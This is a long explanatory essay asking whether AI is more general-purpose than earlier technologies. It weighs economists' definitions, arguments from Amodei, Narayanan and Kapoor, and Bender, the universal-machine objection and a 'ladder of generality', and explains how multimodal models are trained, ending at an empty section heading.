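# Does AI's Combination of Perception, Speech, Planning and Strategy Make It More General-Purpose Than Earlier Technologies?

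## What does it mean for a technology to be general-purpose?

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across much of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters think this label understates AI's significance. Steam engines supplied power and computers carried out instructions, but a single AI system can perceive, hold a conversation, plan and choose a strategy, which these forecasters see as taking over several core functions of the mind at once. Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology like its predecessors, or that its abilities are still too narrow and uneven to compare with a mind's.

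Who is right affects how much change to expect from AI. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues from history that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and in a staggered way, because many frictions slow them down. If AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, Garfinkel expects a much rarer kind of change, with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as the closest precedents. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about the word "general", which people use in several senses. A technology can be very general in one sense and not at all general in another.

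### The economists' definition

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in a 1995 paper, "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?" They observed that whole eras of growth seem to depend on a few such technologies. They described these technologies as widely used, continually improving and having "innovational complementarity", which means that progress in the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it.

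The electric motor has all three marks. Motors drive lathes, streetcars, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners. They also improved until a factory could afford to fit one to every machine. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey describe in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* how that improvement led to invention among the users. In a steam-powered factory, a central drive shaft powered the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This rearrangement, together with new tools that could cut pre-hardened steel, helped make Ford's assembly line possible. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had already pointed out that the gain from motors went well beyond a lower energy bill.

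Economists call the inventing that users do "co-invention". *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) distinguishes general-purpose technologies from other useful ones by the loop between makers and users. Better motors lead factories to invent, and the factories' inventions give motor makers reason to improve the motor again. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as a contrasting case. Such an invention raises productivity growth while it spreads. Once the market saturates, output per hour stays permanently higher but goes back to growing at the old rate.

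Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey use a longer list of criteria. They say a general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, makes many later inventions possible, and contributes to some that transform society, politics or the economy. It has many different applications and no close substitutes, and it starts out crude and grows more complex. They briefly define it as a technology, or closely related group of technologies, that people use widely across most of the economy, that evolves in efficiency and range, and that enables "a cascade of further inventions and innovations".

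They chose the phrase about wide use deliberately, and also offer a stricter version that requires *many uses*. A railway only moves goods and people, but it does so for nearly every industry, so it meets the looser test but not the stricter one. They prefer the looser test, which also includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship.

### Doubts about the category

Scholars disagree about which technologies qualify as general-purpose. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Others count only two or three since the Industrial Revolution. In a 2006 review of the book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr asked why it included ships but not the screw, which complements almost any mechanical device. He also asked why the wheel and the engine should qualify but not the ball bearing or the pulley. Mokyr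 thought the book conflated an input that goes into many products, like electric power, with a single output that many people want, like transport.

Another historian, Alexander Field, challenged the boundary with two examples. The cotton gin had one purpose but arguably enormous consequences, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but made little difference. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes, and that their theory allows a single-purpose machine to matter a great deal. They concede that whether a technology counts as general-purpose is a matter of degree, and compare this to the distinction between capital-intensive and labour-intensive industries, which economists find useful even though it isn't sharp. This seems a fair answer about the pen, but it does less to settle the case of the screw.

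A more damaging doubt is whether the category explains anything. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) tested the theory on electricity, the least controversial example, by comparing manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. They found that electric power brought no general productivity boost and that the gains varied widely between economies. However, *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) found that electrification clearly raised energy productivity in the branches of Swedish industry that put electricity to several uses.

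Bekar and colleagues respond that a boom was never part of the definition. They give the example of lasers, which astronomers, shops and hospitals all use. Many later developments would have been impossible without lasers, but lasers fitted into the existing economy without upheaval. But if a general-purpose technology can arrive without a visible jump in productivity, then classifying AI as one is not much help in predicting how much AI will change, or how soon.

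Recent assessments lean towards counting AI as a general-purpose technology. The OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* finds, on early evidence, that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) appears to be pervasive, to keep improving and to spawn innovation. The IMF (2025) reached a similar conclusion and added that AI is itself a new method of invention. Agrawal and colleagues wrote earlier that AI might be a new general-purpose technology, a further stage of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, one aspect of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all.

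### Three meanings of "more general"

Even if AI is a general-purpose technology, the definitions above provide no scale for judging the forecasters' claim that it is *more* general than electricity or the computer. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares how the American economy reacted to electricity and to information technology. It finds that electrification reached more of the economy, while information technology seemed technologically more "revolutionary". Which of the two was more general therefore depends on the measure used, and there are at least three possible measures.

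*Breadth of use* is how many sectors and tasks people apply a technology to. *Breadth of function* is how many cognitive functions (kinds of mental work, such as perceiving, conversing, planning or choosing a strategy) one system can perform. The *effort of a new use* is how much human work it takes to apply a technology to a task its makers did not build it for.

Electricity has about as much breadth of use as anything can have. Bekar and colleagues suggest illustrating this by considering what stops working when a whole city loses power. But electricity has no breadth of function, since current does not perceive or plan. New uses also take a lot of work. Every socket supplies the same current, but somebody had to invent the refrigerator, and industrial uses such as electroplating took decades to develop.

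A chess program ranks lowest on every criterion. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. Engineers would have had to rebuild most of it to make it book a flight.

An office manager reads contracts, talks to suppliers, draws up next month's rota and decides which complaints are worth fighting, and can switch between these tasks with a sentence of instruction. Redirecting people is not always that easy, and retraining a bookkeeper as a surgeon takes years. Even then, the worker does much of the relearning, and the employer does not have to redesign the worker. Human labour as a whole also has a very wide range of uses, although any one person does only a few jobs.

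AI may resemble a worker, who can be redirected to new tasks, more than it resembles electric current. Programmable computers are already much easier to redirect than motors, and how far that weakens the claim is a separate question. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) makes a version of this claim in *AI and the Economy*, and argues that earlier waves of automation largely targeted manual and routine physical tasks, while AI increasingly affects cognitive and analytical ones. Because every sector involves cognitive work, on this account, AI can influence virtually every sector.

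A technology that can perform many functions may still not be widely used. Bekar and colleagues give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the features of a general-purpose technology but had not spread because nobody had made them efficient enough. Even a technology that works can be expensive to fit into an organisation. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals without a large local pool of health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs six years later, with little benefit to offset them. Much of the work of adopting a technology is adapting everything around it. If performing more functions makes AI spread faster or further than electricity, it will most likely do so by lowering the cost of each new use, which needs to be checked.

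### The AI terms

A *narrow AI* system performs one task, or a small family of tasks, and cannot do others without being rebuilt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking search results and playing chess as examples. A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) takes its wording for this definition from Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, who add that developers may adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on more specific data. A *multimodal model* handles more than one kind of input or output, such as text, images and sound.

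An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with software tools. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a foundation model running in a loop that lets it observe its surroundings, plan, call a tool, update its memory and check the result. Usage has not settled, however. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that some authors call any component that answers a prompt an agent, while others require tools, planning or some control over what happens next.

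A model is also distinct from the product that people use. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model. ChatGPT is a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. When someone reports that "the AI" can do many things, that range of abilities may come from the whole system rather than from the model alone.

The distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI depends on the range of tasks a system can perform, not on how many functions it combines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, classes self-driving cars as narrow systems, even though they perceive the road and plan a path through traffic. A model that handles only text can count as general-purpose under the definition in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

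*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead calls a foundation model narrow if a person has to rewrite its prompts, fine-tune it or rebuild its sources of information whenever the setting changes in a way that matters. Most foundation models are narrow by this definition, which depends on the work people must do to adapt a model to a new use. People who use different definitions may therefore disagree about whether AI is "still narrow" even if they agree about everything it can do.

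### General-purpose technology and general intelligence

A general-purpose technology is different from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines in its glossary as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. That definition compares a machine's abilities with people's, whereas a technology is general-purpose because of how an economy uses it. Electricity qualifies as a general-purpose technology even though it has no intelligence. A machine that matched people at every kind of thinking but never left one laboratory would be an AGI but not yet a general-purpose technology.

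The essay *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* makes the same separation and puts the European Union's AI Act on the economists' side, because the Act defines a general-purpose AI *model* by the wide range of distinct tasks it can competently perform. But that definition doesn't quite match the economists' idea, since a model that hardly anyone used could meet it. "General-purpose AI" in the legal sense is thus a third idea, which requires neither a match with human ability nor any spread through the economy.

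## Why would combining cognitive functions make AI more general than steam, electricity or computers?

The forecasters' case begins with an observation about work. Most jobs mix several kinds of thinking, and a machine that does only one of them leaves a person in place to do the rest. A machine that did all of them could take on a whole piece of work, in trades that otherwise have little in common. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

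1. Most work needs several cognitive functions together.
2. AI performs each of the main ones: it perceives, converses, plans and chooses strategies.
3. It performs them in one system, or in systems that people can join cheaply.
4. Earlier technologies supplied power, or performed one or two functions at most.
5. So AI can enter more kinds of work than earlier technologies could.

Each claim needs different evidence. Studies of whole occupations can show whether most work mixes functions. Tests of vision, dialogue, planning and game-playing show how well AI performs each one. To judge whether one system performs them all, it helps to know how engineers build these systems and whether a model that does well on one kind of test also does well on others. The claim about earlier technologies needs historical evidence. Adoption figures are only loose evidence about the conclusion, because a technology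 may be capable of a kind of work for years before anyone uses it for that work.

It matters a good deal whether one system performs these functions together. When a pipe bursts in a block of flats, the building manager looks at photographs of the ceiling, asks the tenant when the drip began, books the plumber before the plasterer, and decides whether to claim on the insurance or pay the bill and keep the premium down. If the manager had four excellent programs, one for each task, somebody would still have to enter what the photographs show into the second program and copy the tenant's answers into the third. The manager would do that, so the job would survive. If one system could use what it sees to decide what to ask and whom to book, nobody would need to pass information between programs.

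*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sorts AI agents into five levels of generality. An agent at the third level works across several domains that draw on different cognitive capabilities, such as language, logic and creativity. An agent at the fourth level handles most domains of human cognitive work, and one at the fifth handles all of them. An agent therefore moves up this scale by combining cognitive functions. The paper adds that generality alone is not enough to change a society, since a technology must also meet the economists' other criteria.

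### Two versions of the argument

In *The Business of Artificial Intelligence* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2017), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like the internal combustion engine, which gave rise to cars, lorries, chain saws and lawnmowers, and in time to big-box shops and suburbs. They base this on AI's progress in perception, such as recognising speech and images, and in cognition, such as solving problems.

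In 2017, separate systems usually performed these functions. According to the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023), researchers used to train a model for one narrow task, such as labelling images or judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. Even a few years before the workshop, they commonly fine-tuned a base model separately for each task, producing one model for summarising, another for tagging parts of speech, and so on. AI of that period was general in roughly the way electric motors are, in that many devices used the same principle but each did one thing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's version therefore supports the claim that AI performs several functions, but gives little support to the claim that one system combines them.

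Dario Amodei made a much stronger version of this argument in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists "cognitive breadth" among the reasons AI may disrupt work more than earlier technologies did. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he has both inside knowledge and a commercial interest in the subject.

Amodei notes that about 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Machines gradually took over almost all farm work, and the share is now in the low single digits. People found other work, first in factories and later in offices. Amodei thinks they could do so because each wave of machinery affected only a small part of human abilities, so someone replaced by a combine harvester could still operate a factory machine.

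If AI covers most of that range, Amodei expects displaced workers to have fewer jobs to move into, for two reasons. First, entry-level work in finance, consulting and law requires similar general abilities, even though the specific knowledge differs. If a technology disrupted only one of these fields, people could move to the other two, but AI may disrupt all three at once. Second, new technologies usually create new kinds of work for people. A system that matches people's general cognitive profile would be good at those jobs too, which is why Amodei calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans".

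This claim goes further than the conclusion that AI can enter more kinds of work. Historically, the co-invention that follows a general-purpose technology has given people new work. Amodei doesn't deny that this inventing will continue, only that people will necessarily get the resulting jobs. His claim also depends on a future "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks using text, audio, video, a mouse and a keyboard. If AI had lasting gaps in its abilities, people would still do the work it couldn't, although Amodei expects developers to close those gaps.

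The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that earlier technologies complemented cognition, whereas AI emulates it. On this view, electricity is the wrong comparison, however long it took to spread, because AI may belong in a category of its own. But this contrast is too sweeping, because machines have long emulated individual cognitive functions. "Computer" was once a job title for people who worked out astronomical and artillery tables by hand, and machines replaced them. The argument that AI is different therefore has to be that a single machine emulates several cognitive functions.

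The post is a reply to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known statement of the opposing view, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and normal. They do not think that treating AI as a humanlike intelligence is accurate or useful for understanding its effects on society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The law professor Paul Ohm, in *The New "Normal"* (2026), welcomes this framing because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the coming decades will be unlike anything before. That seems right for forecasts about society, but it is less helpful for the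 post's premises, since anyone can check whether a system converses or plans without first deciding who bears the burden of proof.

Narayanan also has a more specific reason to doubt that AI will simply take a worker's place. In the 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan points out that factory owners who simply replaced steam engines with electric power did not get the gains they expected, and that new factory layouts took about 40 years to develop. This comparison is a good warning that the largest gains may take a long time. It is weaker evidence that AI cannot do a worker's job at all, because employers designed that job for something that can see, talk and plan.

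The premise that work mixes functions also supports the critics' case. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and answering for the result. If a job requires many things together, AI that can't do one of them may be unable to replace the worker. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan knows of no identified ability in which radiologists beat AI that would explain this. If jobs are more than bundles of tasks, even a complete list of cognitive functions would leave out part of what employers pay for.

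### Counting the combinations

Adding cognitive functions to AI could matter more than it first appears to, because some work needs several at once. Suppose that every kind of work needs some combination of perceiving, conversing, planning and choosing a strategy. Reading a water meter needs only perception, negotiating with an insurer needs conversation and strategy, and handling a burst pipe from start to finish needs all four.

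Any of 15 combinations of the four functions may be needed: 4 contain a single function, 6 contain two, 4 contain three and 1 contains all four. A technology covers a combination only if it has every function in it. With one function it covers 1 of the 15, with two it covers 3, with three it covers 7, and with all four it covers 15. In general, a technology with *n* functions covers 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

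Each new function more than doubles the number of possible combinations. All the old combinations remain, the new function can be added to each of them, and it can also be useful by itself. The fourth function therefore adds 8 combinations, more than the 7 available from the first three. Four unconnected technologies with one function each cover only 4 of the 15 combinations. The other 11 become available only if someone or something links the functions.

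This is only an illustration, because it gives every combination equal weight, while an economy may have a lot of one kind of work and very little of another. If every task needed just one function, and the four kinds of task were equally common, each function would add 25 percentage points of coverage, and combining them would add nothing extra. If instead half of all work needed all four functions, and the other 14 combinations shared the rest equally, a technology with three functions would cover 25% of the work, and adding the fourth would raise that to 100%. The more work mixes functions, the less a technology with only some of them can do by itself, and the more coverage rises when the last one is added.

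The count also assumes that the system performs every function without error. Suppose it gets each function right nine times in ten, and that failures are independent. It will complete a task that needs all four only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Averaged over the 15 combinations, its success rate is about 80%. Real systems could do better or worse. A system that plans well may notice that it has misread a photograph and look again, or it may base a careful plan on the misreading.

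The third assumption is that combining functions costs nothing. Four functions can be paired in six ways, and if different programs perform them, someone may have to make each pair exchange information in a form both can use. When that costs more than employing a person to transfer the information, the extra combinations are possible but not worth building.

The count also depends on which functions are included. If skilled movement is added as a fifth function, there are 31 combinations, and a system with the four cognitive functions covers 15 of them. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers treat physical interaction as adding to a system's generality but not as required for it. That is reasonable as a definition, but a plumber's work requires physical interaction. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues at Google and its parent company Alphabet wrote in *AI and the Opportunity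 for Shared Prosperity* (2024) that robotics had advanced more slowly than AI for knowledge work, and that a significant part of the economy's work takes place in the physical world.

### Steam, electricity, writing and the computer

It is easier to judge case by case the claim that earlier technologies supplied power or performed one or two functions. The comparison should include writing because it is on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of general-purpose technologies and has more to do with thinking than steam does.

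| Technology | Perceiving | Conversing | Planning | Choosing a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Almost none: a governor responds to the engine's speed | None | None | None |
| Electricity | Carries signals from sensors | Carries speech between people | None | None |
| Writing | None | Carries words between people | Preserves people's plans | Preserves people's strategies |
| Computer with conventional programs | Narrow cases, such as barcodes | Fixed menus and forms | Well-defined problems, such as routes and timetables | Games with fixed rules, such as chess |

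Steam easily fits the premise that earlier technologies did not combine cognitive functions. The only part of a steam engine that resembles one is the governor, a pair of spinning weights that slows the engine when it runs too fast, which is a very slight form of sensing. Electricity also fits. It did more for communication, but a telephone carries a conversation between two people without taking part in it.

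Writing is a harder case for the argument. It spread through law, trade, science and religion, and it supports almost every kind of mental work, yet it performs none of the four functions. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent but always give the same answer when questioned. Likewise, people can record figures in a ledger, but they have to add them up themselves. So a technology can support nearly all mental work without performing any of these functions, as long as people do the thinking.

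The conclusion is ambiguous about what "entering" a kind of work means. If it means that people use the technology there, AI can hardly surpass electricity or writing, which are already in almost every workplace. AI has an advantage only if "entering" means performing part of the thinking that the work requires. The argument is therefore much stronger evidence that AI has a wider range of functions than that it will be more widely used.

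The computer raises the most serious difficulty because its row in the table has an entry in every column, but different programs produce those entries. A chess program, for example, cannot read a barcode. The underlying limitation, as Ben-Ishai and colleagues describe it, is that earlier digital technologies needed precise, step-by-step instructions for each task, whereas modern AI can learn from examples. Learning from examples did not by itself make systems broad. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) gives the example of a credit-risk model, which may judge borrowers more accurately than people do, but nobody would expect it to summarise a company's earnings call.

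The premise is therefore true of most individual programs but not of computers as a whole. Comparing all of AI with a single older program unfairly favors AI, and it is debatable whether AI counts as one technology.

### The universal-machine objection

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. For each symbol the machine reads, a table of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which rule to apply next. Turing showed that one such machine, the *universal machine*, can do whatever any of the others can do if somebody writes the other machine's table of rules on its tape for it to follow.

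Modern computers are practical versions of that idea, with limited memory. Given enough memory and time, an ordinary computer can carry out any procedure written as a finite set of exact steps. Turing also proved that there are questions no such procedure can answer, but those limits apply to every computer program.

The objection is that AI cannot be more general than computers, because an AI model is a computer program. When it describes a photograph or plans a journey, the chips running it are doing an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Any universal machine with enough memory could do the same arithmetic, if slowly. Computers can therefore do everything AI can, and they also do a great deal without it, such as running payrolls and simulating bridges. On this view, the major advance in generality was the universal machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936.

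In *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in *The American Scholar*, Halpern makes a similar point using Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Most readers have taken this as a limit, meaning that the machine can do *only* what people know how to order. Halpern emphasises that it can also do *all* that they know how to order. He therefore argues that new feats show that people have found new algorithms, or exact procedures for a task, while the computer is still doing what it always did.

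The researchers who named the field of artificial intelligence made a similar assumption. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes their proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, which rests on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They already had a general machine but lacked these descriptions.

Amodei answers the objection in a footnote. Computers are general "in a sense", Amodei writes, but on their own they lack most human cognitive abilities, even though they far exceed people at a few things such as arithmetic. Systems built on top of computers, including AI, now have a wide range of those abilities. The qualification "on their own" matters because Turing's result guarantees only that a universal machine will run a suitable program if somebody supplies one, and that program may be hard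 to find.

Halpern's reading of Lovelace strengthens the reply more than Halpern intended. For decades, nobody knew how to order a computer to recognise a face, because people can't say how they do it themselves and so had no procedure to write down. Machine learning avoided this problem by having the computer adjust a program to fit examples. Halpern could fairly respond that the learning method is also an algorithm that people wrote. But an employer deciding what to automate needs to know which programs exist and what a new one would cost. The computer of 1950 and the AI system of 2026 differ greatly in those respects, although the same theorem applies to both.

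The objection holds if "more general" refers to the range of tasks a machine could perform in principle, because AI is no more general than the computer in that sense. The forecasters have to mean something else, and the most promising candidate is how much effort it takes to put a technology to a new use.

### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to describe that effort, though they reject most of the forecasters' conclusions. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* presents a "ladder of generality", in which each rung is a more flexible and general way of computing than the one below it. The lowest rung is special-purpose hardware, followed by programmable computers, stored-program computers, machine learning, deep learning, pretrained models and instruction-tuned models. Each step up reduces the work needed to get a computer to do something new.

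To see how, suppose the building manager wants to sort tenants' complaints into urgent ones and ones that can wait. This is roughly what each rung would require:

| Rung | What somebody has to do |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | Build a machine for this one job |
| Programmable computer | Rewire or reset an existing machine |
| Stored-program computer | Write exact rules and load them as a program |
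| Machine learning | Collect and label many old complaints, and choose which features the program should consider |
| Deep learning | Collect and label complaints, and let a neural network find the features |
| Pretrained model | Label a much smaller set and fine-tune a model that has already learned from general text |
| Instruction-tuned model | Describe in a sentence or two what counts as urgent |

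A stored-program computer is a practical version of Turing's universal machine. Moving up the ladder from there changes only how much effort tasks take, not which tasks are possible in principle, so we can use the ladder to answer the objection without contradicting Turing.

Later AI methods can also perform more functions. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how machine learning let systems find relationships in structured databases, and how deep learning extended this to sensory data taken directly from the world, such as images and sound. Pretrained models then let people converse with a machine about almost anything. The paper identifies this as the point when AI changed from an application into a general-purpose technology that people can configure for particular uses. For example, an instruction-tuned model that accepts images can look at a photograph of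 a damaged ceiling, write to the tenant and propose an order for the repairs, without the property manager having to commission a separate program for each task.

The ladder can support either side. The forecasters take it to show that AI is more general than earlier computing in a way that matters economically. Narayanan and Kapoor see continuity, because AI occupies the latest rungs of a ladder people have been climbing since the 1940s. They do not know what the next rungs will be, or whether the ladder leads to a dead end. Programming has also become easier many times before. Narayanan's keynote describes several waves of programming tools since machine code, each of which made programmers almost ten times as productive, while employment in software engineering grew roughly 10,000-fold.

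Instruction-tuned models seem to change the kind of effort needed to give a machine a new task. Earlier methods required someone who knew how to build a machine, write a procedure or prepare a set of examples. With an instruction-tuned model, it is sometimes enough to know what you want, so the person who understands the work can redirect the machine without a programmer, much as a manager redirects an employee. I would not call that a difference in kind on its own, but it is a larger change than another tenfold gain for programmers.

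Some new uses of AI still take a lot of work to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor note that language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. For tasks outside that set, DeepLearning.AI's *Large language models are general but not that general* gives the example of using a web browser. Developers may have to build many simulated environments to train a model to do this, while a typical person needs far less practice. The developer usually pays for this work once for all users, so people can adopt a new use at almost no cost even if it was expensive to create.

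Checking the results takes effort too. The manager can describe "urgent" in a sentence, but finding out whether the model misses gas leaks takes longer. Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without human supervision, and being reliable where mistakes could do serious harm. By this argument, a hospital that wants software to dose patients unsupervised would still need a purpose-built program. Narayanan adds that each time a model becomes more capable, it needs to be evaluated again in law, journalism and every other setting where people might use it.

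A new use of a model can also require ordinary software around it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social media recommendation systems use increasingly general models but still depend on other code that can run to about a million lines. In reply, oliviahelens observes that AI now writes much of that kind of code, and gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which wrote about 90% of its own code. If so, AI makes new uses easier both by following instructions and by helping to build whatever the instructions cannot provide.

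### Is AI's generality its own?

AI runs on computers, and computers run on electricity, so AI's breadth of use comes largely from theirs. A new model can reach an office within hours of its release because the office already has electricity, computers, an internet connection and decades of digital records. Ben-Ishai and colleagues list the economic advantages that AI shares with earlier digital technologies, such as the low cost of making another copy. They also describe AI as a connector between existing digital and physical applications. In that role, its usefulness depends on the applications it can connect.

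AI's breadth of function comes from the trained model. An electricity supply cannot describe a photograph or answer a tenant's letter, and neither can a computer without a suitable program. If somebody deletes the model, the computer works as well as before but loses those abilities.

General-purpose technologies also normally depend on older ones. Computers need electricity, and power stations have long used steam turbines to generate it. Electricity still counts as general-purpose, so relying on an older technology doesn't disqualify a newer one.

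AI's dependence on electricity and computers affects how people should compare these technologies. By the power-cut test that Bekar and colleagues suggest, AI can never rank above electricity, since a power cut stops AI as well. It also doesn't make sense to credit AI with the full value of a task that also needed a computer, a network and a power station. A fairer test holds those fixed and measures how many more tasks people can hand over once they have the model, and how much work each one takes to set up.

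## Is AI one technology, or many under one name?

The forecasters assume that "AI" names one thing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that it never has. John McCarthy coined the term for the Dartmouth proposal, whose topics ranged from programming languages to artificial neurons, and Bender, a linguist, says it was a marketing term from the start. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of the same face and generate text. Anyone who imagines one machine doing all this will suppose it can learn almost anything. According to Bender, these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even where some share components. Chatbots strengthen the illusion of a single machine because people instinctively imagine a mind behind fluent text, and sellers can use that impression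 to promote quite different products under the same name.

If Bender is right, the argument fails because it wrongly assumes that AI performs its functions in one system, or in systems that people can easily join. Saying that "AI" can see because a face-matching program exists, and can strategize because a Go program exists, would be like saying that "machinery" can weave and lift because looms and cranes exist.

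### When each function had its own program

For most of its history, AI was many technologies under one name. Image processing, speech, planning and theorem proving each had their own researchers, conferences and journals, as Bender notes. Methods also differed. Medical diagnosis programs of the 1970s followed IF/THEN rules that engineers had elicited from experts, while game programs searched through possible moves. Machine learning later replaced many of the rules, but *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a diagnostic program that still couldn't use an MRI scan until somebody had turned it into features such as "large spots on the liver".

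In 2016, just after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argued that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence". AlphaGo couldn't play chess, and IBM's quiz program Watson couldn't play Go. Engineers could keep adding programs to a self-driving car, including one that chatted about restaurants, but according to the essay, general intelligence depended on how well the abilities worked together.

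Bender distinguishes several things that researchers call generalisation. A system may work on data it was not trained on. One type of algorithm may learn different tasks from different data, although each trained system remains a specialist. Researchers may also hope for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. The neural networks of 2016 fit the second description. A model that translates, transcribes and describes photographs with the same trained network doesn't fit any of the three well, because its tasks share much more than an algorithm, but it need not learn as flexibly as a person.

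### How one network came to handle several functions

In 2022, DeepMind built an early example called Gato, which used a single network of about 1.2 billion adjustable numbers, called *weights*, to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned mostly by imitating recorded examples of 604 tasks, and it did many of them only moderately well. It is of historical interest now, but larger models still use its basic idea of putting every kind of input and output into one common format.

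The units of that format are *tokens*. For text, a token is a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used a vocabulary of about 131,000 text tokens, another 131,000 or so for images and about 4,000 for sound. It turned each second of sound into 40 tokens, so a ten-second voice message becomes a string of 400. Other designs have no fixed vocabulary. In one version tested in *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), software cuts a picture 224 pixels square into 256 patches, each 14 pixels square and represented as a list of 588 colour values.

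The network then represents each token as a *vector*, a list of numbers (between 384 and 2,048 of them in Khandelwal and colleagues' models). At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet", attention can link "it" to the road, or to the chicken if the last word is changed to "tired". Image patches are vectors too, so attention can update the vector for the word "leak" with information from the part of a photograph that shows a leak.

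Developers train the network to predict the next token. At each point in the training data, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. Predicting a picture's caption well requires something like perception, and predicting the answer to a question well requires something like conversation. Some models are trained differently on pictures. Tong and colleagues' network predicts text token by token, but it learns to produce an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

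It is not obvious why prediction produces so many abilities. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* repeats a conjecture that completing text happened to be about the right difficulty, with plenty of free data, and that doing it well required models to learn much else about the world. Early versions of ChatGPT interpreted "it" as the trophy in "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small". Later versions correctly chose the suitcase, which requires some knowledge of trophies and suitcases.

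A model that can predict what a plan looks like may still be unable to carry one out, so developers add a further stage called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a multi-step task, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. Weak perception can hold this stage back. *Gym-V* (2026) describes training agents on visual puzzles and games, either from images alone or from images with captions. On a puzzle about finding the longest path, the agent that saw only images made little progress. The agent with captions soon approached the best possible score, so it could evidently learn to plan the path once it knew what was in the picture.

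Finally, the model needs a way to affect the world outside the conversation. Developers train it to write requests in a set format. A request might name a calendar program and a date to look up. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation as more tokens. The model can therefore use a calculator, a database or the telephone network, even though none of them is part of it.

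### Following one request

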